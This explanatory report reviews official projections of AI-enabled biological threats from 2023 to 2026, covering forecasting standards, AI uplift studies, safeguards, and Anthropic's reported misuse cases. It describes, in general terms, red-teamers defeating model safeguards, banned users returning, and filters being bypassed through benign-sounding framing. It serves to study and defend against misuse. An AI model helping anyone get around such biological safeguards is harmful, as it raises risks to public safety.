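# Government and Commission Projections of AI-Enabled Biological Threats, 2023 to 2026

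## How official bodies make projections and how they can be checked

Governments, intelligence agencies and expert commissions publish projections of threats to their countries. A projection is a statement about what will or may happen, with or without a date or probability. From 2023, several of these bodies, mainly in the United States and Britain, began publishing projections that artificial intelligence (AI) would make it easier to attack people with biological weapons, meaning disease-causing organisms or toxins. Governments use such projections to decide, for example, what to require of AI developers or of companies that sell made-to-order DNA, so it matters whether the projections turn out right.

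### Why the projections began in 2023

The worry that new technology will soon let untrained people do what previously took experts is older than modern AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, traces it to the 1980s. Synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and gene editing each prompted this warning. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, describes this "de-skilling" story as already dominant in policy discussion.

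Concern extended to chatbots once they became publicly available. The UK government's 2023 forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that the technology would put very dangerous agents within reach of people with little laboratory training. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group using ordinary internet search.

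President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, commissioned two reviews of AI and biological risk, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies, the body of scientists that advises the US government. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data than for general ones. It also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that carry out nucleic acid synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order and who they are.

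### Two routes to harm

Sandbrink distinguished two ways AI could contribute to a biological attack, and the same distinction appears in most of the official assessments. One is through large language models, AI systems trained mostly on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. These models can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it at a beginner's level and raise points the user did not know to ask about. If they add to the danger, they do so mainly by letting more people do what only trained people can do now.

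The other route is through biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data that predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. These tools mostly help people who already have skill, and the concern is that they could make the worst possible attack worse. A forecast about design tools therefore depends on how well the designs work in a laboratory, where many fail, while a forecast about language models depends on how well beginners do with a chatbot. The two routes can also merge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, developers are adding chat interfaces to design tools, though little research exists on how much this helps people without training.

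Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with AI's help, compared with what the person could do without it. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift studies therefore compare people who have an AI model with people who have, say, only the internet. Because weapons treaties and national security laws restrict such research, scientists usually test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous ones.

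### From information to a weapon

A group that wants to carry out a biological attack generally needs knowledge, then materials and equipment, then laboratory skill, then production in quantity, and finally a means of delivery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that forecasters tend to look only at the start of this sequence. A biological agent still has to be made into a weapon, each later stage takes different skills, and a failure at any stage can ruin the earlier work.

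As an illustration with invented numbers, if a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the five steps, and success at one step does not affect the others, its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance at a single step to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to just under 6 per cent. If AI does so at every step, the overall chance is 59 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about what a chatbot can explain may therefore still differ tenfold about the chance of a successful attack, because they disagree about how many steps the explanation helps with.

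Most of the argument is over laboratory skill, and in particular over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds:

- Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. A chatbot can do little about it, though laboratory robots might in time remove the need for it.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a method that someone could write down but usually has not.
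- Communal tacit knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could lower this barrier and the barrier of unwritten adjustments.

Some historical evidence supports the view that tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon that a Russian institute had already designed, but still took five years to produce it. The staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and even then adapting the method to the site took years. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a review of earlier research, found that studies of would-be terrorists' actual activities consistently highlight the difficulties they faced.

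Other researchers find this too reassuring. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the debate fails to separate routine bench skills, which beginners pick up in weeks or months, from expert judgment, which takes years and may not be needed for a dangerous outcome. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Experiments have not settled the matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that AI did not significantly increase the number of beginners who completed a sequence of laboratory work, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, traced part of that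 result to wrong advice from the models of the time.

Every forecast depends on a disputed assumption about how much of an obstacle hands-on skill is, whether or not its writers state it. Someone who thinks it is the main obstacle will discount each improvement in chatbots, while someone who thinks it is a minor one will see the same improvement as a rise in risk. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, British intelligence analysts should declare such assumptions and separate judgments based on information from those based on assumptions alone.

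### Four kinds of claim

A warning about AI and biology may concern what models can do, who gains access to a capability, whether attacks occur, or when. Writers often conflate these, although one does not follow from another. For example, a developer may keep a capable model from the public, and many people may have access to a dangerous capability without any of them wanting to use it. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which supports Britain's public register of national risks, officials weigh attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets before scoring the likelihood of an attack; evidence that AI models have improved is relevant only to capability.

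A projection can be checked later only if it names an event or measurable state and a time by which to expect it, so that it can turn out false. All the sentences in this table are invented.

| Subject of the claim | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | "AI could enable the design of dangerous agents." | "By 31 December 2025 a public AI model will outscore the average virologist on a named test." |
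| Who gains access | "Powerful biological tools may spread more widely." | "By 31 December 2025 anyone will be able to download a model that passes a named test." |
| Whether attacks occur | "AI could help terrorists to use biological weapons." | "By 31 December 2025 a government will publicly report a biological attack planned with AI." |
| When | "Beginners will soon complete advanced laboratory work with AI." | "A controlled trial published during 2025 will show that AI doubles beginners' completion rate." |

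A statement that an attack "could" happen is true as long as an attack is possible, so no number of years without one would prove it wrong. Such statements help planners decide what to prepare for, but nobody can score their accuracy. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) advises analysts against writing "if X were to occur then Y might happen" because the phrase implies a judgment without stating one. Similarly, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, says analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can assess their accuracy afterwards.

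A projection's time horizon, the period it covers, can also be ambiguous. The CIA surveyed readers of intelligence reports about common expressions and found no agreement on the phrase "next few years". According to the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 19 per cent took it to mean two to three years, 30 per cent two to four, and 34 per cent two to five. Even "by 2025" could mean by the first day of the year or by the last.

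### Probability words

Intelligence analysts express likelihood in a set of standard words, known as estimative language. The CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which looks back on a Cold War estimate of a possible Soviet attack, describes the task as deciding how likely the event was and then finding words that would convey that exact judgment to the reader. The National Intelligence University traces the present American rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, after which Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, put that requirement into practice in 2007.

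The directive fixes seven bands of probability. Britain's probability yardstick, the government's table linking words to ranges, also has seven.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
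| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales match fairly well at the top and less well in the middle. A 42 per cent chance, for example, is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one. The British bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. Neither scale includes "could", "may" or "might".

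Analysts in both countries distinguish probability from confidence, which describes how sound the basis for a judgment is. An analyst may, for example, have high confidence that an event is unlikely. The American rules forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to stop readers from confusing them.

A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the American scale cumbersome and says that analysts seldom apply it. The directive covers only the intelligence agencies, so readers have no official table to consult when a commission of former politicians or a panel of scientists writes "likely".

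### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and an outcome, the Brier score gives a simple measure of its accuracy:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. For example, an analyst might have judged in 2023 that an event was "likely" by the end of 2025. The British range for that word is 55 to 75 per cent, so p can be set at the midpoint, 0.65. The forecast then scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 if the event happened and (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225 if it did not. A person who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

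Using the midpoint of the range affects the score. If the event had happened, the bottom of the range would have given 0.2025 and the top 0.0625, so the same word could produce scores that differ by more than a factor of three. A single score is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The measure is useful only as an average over many forecasts.

### Rare events and warnings that change the outcome

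Attacks with biological weapons are rare, so forecasts of them are hard to judge by results. If one forecaster puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 2 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, the first forecast implies a 94 per cent chance of three years without an attack, and the second a 99.7 per cent chance. After three such years, a reader who initially found the two equally credible should favour the second by only about 51 to 49, although the estimates differ by a factor of twenty. Three years without an attack do count heavily against a forecast of 50 per cent a year, which implies only a one in eight chance of them.

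The official vocabulary for low probabilities is coarse. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the criteria for Britain's classified national security risk assessment, which generally include an event if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. On the yardstick, both that probability and a probability of 1 in 25, which is 4,000 times as high, are a "remote chance".

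A warning can also prompt people to prevent the predicted harm, which makes the prediction hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that their models had reached a dangerous level of capability. If no beginner ever uses one of these models in an attack, that could mean either that the danger never existed or that the safeguards stopped someone. The same problem arises with DNA screening and with any police operation that a warning sets off.

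This defence could excuse every false alarm, so it deserves weight only when there is evidence that a countermeasure took effect before the forecast's deadline and impeded the predicted harm. That evidence may be hard to get because governments often classify the data, particularly on how states use AI. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one if nobody acts and one if the countermeasure goes ahead. Only the forecast whose condition is met can then be scored.

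## What had been observed by December 2026

By December 2026, researchers knew a good deal about how well AI models answer biology questions, less about how much they help people in a laboratory, and very little about who had tried to misuse them. Projections about the models are therefore easier to check than projections about attackers.

### What the models can do

The longest series of official measurements comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October.

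AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates in relevant fields, or similar experience, scored 38 per cent. In 2022 AI models' scores were about 60 per cent of the experts' score. A model first outscored the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61 per cent, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

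Experts in biology scored 44 per cent on questions about failed experiments. The best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, which works out at a little over 80 per cent. Other language models marked these answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to validate such marking.

AISI also had models write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and scored each protocol out of ten. A score below five meant something essential was missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. In mid-2025, models first outscored experts at answering beginners' questions about photographs of laboratory work.

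The models could find DNA sequences in online databases, but they had a notable weakness in designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Journalists were still citing this limit in October 2026, when the models were at least a year old (for example, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

The Virology Capabilities Test is narrower and harder. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, released it with academic partners in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists, answering only questions within their own specialities, averaged about 22 per cent, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44 per cent.

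The newest result comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December. OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 per cent, against 21.6 per cent for the experts, and did equally well on an updated version of the test that leaves less room for shortcuts. SecureBio tested a version of the model without the usual biological filters and excluded questions it refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less from the model.

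Progress between the most recent models has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but it did worse on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

Scores are lower when a model has to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records, each ending where the scientists had to choose their next step. They marked the agents' choices against the laboratory's decisions. The two best agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a beginner would not know which hint to give. The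 test is small, however, and a laboratory's own decision is not always the only good one.

Older tests may also overstate the models' abilities by using tidy material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks and argued that images chosen for scientific papers lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, that many existing test tasks have become too easy to show differences between models. Recent gains have come mainly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. A model that scores no better than its predecessor on an old test may still have improved on the harder tasks.

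These results all concern language models. In work on biological design tools, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus of a kind that infects bacteria. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature.

Language models may also make it harder to control access to design tools. Some developers withhold details of their tools, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that AISI built with SecureBio to see whether coding agents can re-create design tools from published papers. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks and in some cases exceeded the published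 baseline. If agents can also re-create tools whose developers have withheld details, withholding them will protect those tools less than the developers hope.

### Help with written work

Researchers first studied uplift on paper, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In 2023 RAND ran a red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. Some teams planned a biological attack using a language model and the internet, and others used only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported in January 2024 that experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study tested chatbots from 2023, and the researchers advised people to keep monitoring later ones.

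By 2025 a similarly designed experiment had given a different result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes trials in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

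AISI found a similar effect for laboratory protocols. People without expertise who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. This is a smaller difference than being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

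Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with language models outperformed them on three. However, the models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

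A multiple can make modest skill sound impressive. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives accuracy rates of 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. These rounded figures imply a ratio of 3.4, so they are only a rough guide, but if they are about right, the beginners with AI still got most of the tasks wrong.

### Help in a real laboratory

Early laboratory studies were too small to settle much. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people do basic laboratory work, some using Claude and some using only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people thought. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with employees who had never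 done such work.

The main evidence is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction.

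The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus widely used in research. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

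In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but was significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller stages, and a larger share of the AI group completed the stage in 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, although it did not help them finish.

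So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Given the low success rate in the internet group, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12 and 27 per cent.

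After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models' effect on beginners in mid-2025 was therefore probably positive and probably modest, and was unlikely to have raised their chance of success by a factor of more than about two and a half. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

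The November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes it harder to take the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any bench work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. The laboratory notebooks showed that many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

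The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent. If all 60 people had started from a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is optimistic, because people who chose well may also have been better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made, and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift.

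Such a trial would be affordable. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks. That is less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one leading test of models, which had no human participants to train.

### Why the results differ

Beginners with AI did far better than people without it on written and computer-based tasks, but not clearly better in laboratory work. In this table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with AI having no effect.

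| Study | What the researchers measured | AI group relative to internet group | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Odds of writing a workable protocol | 4.7 | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completion of the three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | Success at a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

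The studies measured different things, so their ratios are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

One reason for the gap is that language models can produce written plans, so someone who copies a good answer will get a good mark even without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same person has to carry out every step.

Wrong advice also matters more in a laboratory, where an experiment based on it fails, than on a written test, where a marker may give credit for a plan that looks sensible. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often cannot. Their participants seem to have noticed the problem. People in the AI group found the models less helpful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while people in the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped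 them.

Some skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Models can now comment on photographs, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one.

It is less clear whether practice with AI would close the gap. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, says that beginners in its internal studies could complete hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI has published few details of those studies, and more determined participants might both use a model more and succeed more often, so the Massachusetts result deserves more weight for now.

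A written-plan study provides some evidence about whether AI helps people plan, but little about whether they could carry out the plan. The laboratory trial is better evidence of whether they could carry it out, but the models it used were more than a year old by December 2026.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Little evidence from real-world use was available until 10 September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published such evidence. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

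Two of the cases concerned gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. One involved a platform that gave virologists at civilian and military institutions access to AI models. Some of the research was to take place at a military institute, which added to Anthropic's concern. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests that first drew its attention. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The other case involved a researcher who worked with Claude for several weeks. All the work took place on Anthropic's weakest models because filters protected the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models had provided limited and mainly clerical help.

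In another case, work from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory reached Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The filters did not stop it because its stated purpose was to weaken a virus. The remaining two cases involved state-supported research on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The filters let most of this through too, because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds.

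Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz in an interview for The New York Times that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for weapons (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

The circumstances are suspicious but could have innocent explanations. All the users had hidden their locations, but Anthropic does not offer its service in those regions, so anyone there who wanted to use Claude, even to develop a vaccine, would have had to do the same. One researcher working on toxins obscured the identity of some substances in official progress reports. This is harder to explain innocently, although scientists sometimes keep unpublished work vague for ordinary reasons.

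Two former American officials who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release took a darker view. Andrew Weber, who had been responsible for the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. This claim goes further than Anthropic's published evidence. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

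The five cases also do not show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that researchers linked to states of concern want to use its models and go to some trouble to do so. It did not conclude that a biological threat made worse by Claude is imminent.

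Everyone in the five cases was a working scientist, and several had institutional backing. The cases are therefore relevant to projections that AI will help states and specialists, but they offer almost no evidence for or against the more common projection that it will help untrained people.

### Stronger safeguards since 2025

Anthropic first applied stricter biological safeguards, which its internal rules call AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. The main new measure was a set of automated filters that monitor users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. As of September 2025, only the Opus 4 family had this protection.

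A year later Anthropic was also worried about more skilled users. It said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it could no longer say this of its newest models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 and other models with filters that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including many with legitimate uses. It now argues that a company cannot tell good purposes from bad ones with filters alone, and should give the most advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

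OpenAI also added safeguards in 2025. It gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused one category of hazardous request when the separate filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

AISI has tested whether such protections hold. In two tests six months apart, on leading models released in 2024 and 2025, its specialists tried to get a model to answer forbidden biological questions reliably. This took them 10 minutes in the first test and more than seven hours in the second. AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer, but it has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested.

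These measures are less effective for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the protections and the developer cannot fix a weakness afterwards. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company's safeguards may therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability by less than a year, unless developers of downloadable models find a way to leave the capability out.

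### Attacks and plots

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known biological attack in which AI had helped the attackers cause mass casualties. In October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, EconoTimes reported.

Less is known about failed or early-stage plots. Anthropic reported no planned attack in any of its five cases. But police and prosecutors may not release what they find on a suspect's computer until a trial, and intelligence agencies may never release it, so a plot from 2025 or 2026 could have involved a chatbot without the public knowing. Someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer would also leave no record with an AI company.

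## The UK government's 2023 forecast of risks to 2025

On 25 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper on advanced AI with two annexes. Annex B, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is a short forecast of how criminals, terrorists and others might use generative AI, which creates new content such as text or images. The government later claimed in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that it was the first government to publish a formal assessment of what advanced AI can do and the risks it brings.

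Annex B uses the official probability yardstick, and its deadline has passed, so some of its judgments can now be checked. There is no sign that anyone has revised them with hindsight, as the update log for the papers (UK government, 2023) lists only one change, the addition of a further annex in April 2025.

### Sources, scope and deadline

The forecast drew on research, intelligence assessments, expert advice and published material, but it did not identify them or give a source or confidence level for any individual judgment. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a statement about terrorists comes from secret reporting on real groups or from a general view of what chatbots can do. Of these sources, the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentioned only the intelligence assessments, which may have encouraged readers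 to assume that secret evidence supported the judgments on weapons.

The forecast excludes military uses of generative AI. This is a large exclusion for biology, because a state weapons programme has the laboratories and trained staff that a terrorist group usually lacks. Most of the possible misuse cases that Anthropic described in 2026 involved state-backed scientists, so they are at best a partial test of this forecast.

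*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* gives two different time frames for its forecast. The summary states that "by 2025" generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. A later passage repeats this almost word for word, but replaces "by 2025" with "over the next 18 months", a period that ends in late April 2025 if counted from publication. A reader who saw only the title could reasonably think the forecast ran until 31 December 2025.

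Developments in the eight months between those dates included Anthropic's first use of its stricter biological safeguards. The verdicts below are the same for either date, though some would have been harder to reach in April.

### The judgments that bear on biology

Seven statements in Annex B bear on biological weapons, directly or by implication. Four carry a word from the yardstick.

| Judgment | Yardstick word | Range | Verdict |
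|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will enable less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks previously out of their reach | Almost certainly | 95–100% | Untestable for biology |
| Dependence on physical supply chains will remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% | True |
| Generative AI will speed up some converging technologies, including biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Probably true |
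| People will feel the added risk from this convergence after 2025 | Likely | 55–75% | Untestable |
| Generative AI has the potential to improve terrorists' weapons development and attack planning | None | None | Untestable |
| People can use generative AI to assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons | None | None | True, but not a forecast |
| Other barriers will persist, but AI could speed up their fall | None | None | First half true, second half untestable |

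### Less sophisticated attackers

The judgment about less sophisticated attackers is the most alarming of the seven. The summary describes it as almost certain that AI would enable them to conduct attacks they could not have managed before. The body describes it as almost certain only that AI would continue to lower the barriers to such attacks. The difference is important because the lowered barriers may still stop some attackers.

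Neither version mentions biology. The stronger version would be true if a single novice used a chatbot to break into a company's computers, even if no novice ever came close to a biological weapon. Neither version has its own date or defines a "less-sophisticated" attacker.

Even outside biology, the evidence is less direct than one might expect. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* reviewed recent misuse of AI. Its examples from 2025 were a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign and North Korean operatives who used AI to obtain jobs fraudulently at large American companies. Both involved organised groups linked to states, and they mainly show AI helping already capable attackers work faster and at larger scale. AI may well also enable less capable people to commit fraud and hacking, but these cases do not establish that.

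The public record to the end of 2025 contains no biological attack by an untrained person whom AI had made capable of it. The stronger version of the forecast, if it covers biological weapons, would therefore count as unfulfilled. The weaker version has some support from the studies of written tasks, but less from the main laboratory trial. The fairest reading is that the sentence makes no definite prediction about biology, and quoting it as one would be misleading.

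### Physical supply chains

The forecast also stated that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks. This was true at both deadlines. An attacker still needed materials and equipment that no chatbot could provide, and no AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties had come to light.

But anything that causes some difficulty is "an impediment", so the judgment could have been wrong only if obtaining materials had stopped being a problem altogether. Annex B does not state how large the impediment was or how fast it was shrinking, both of which a planner would want to know.

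*Frontier AI*, the discussion paper the UK government published on the same day, was less reassuring on this point. It noted that AI posed particular risks where biological and chemical supply chains already had vulnerabilities. The two statements are compatible, since supply chains with vulnerabilities can still be a barrier, but Annex B did not mention the vulnerabilities.

Later experiments have done little to test this judgment, since the Massachusetts laboratory trial did not examine whether people could obtain what they needed. The evidence is therefore mostly the absence of attacks, which could have many other explanations, including a lack of people who want to carry them out.

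### The passage on weapon instruction

Annex B has one passage specifically about instructions for weapons, in a list of the most significant risks that could appear by 2025. It gives no probability. The passage said that people can use generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that the leading companies were building safeguards of varying effectiveness. It also said that other barriers would persist, such as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, but that these had been falling and generative AI "could accelerate this trend".

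People could already assemble knowledge with AI in 2023, so that statement was a description rather than a forecast, and it leaves open whether AI gave them any uplift. The remark about safeguards was also a description, and later tests confirmed it.

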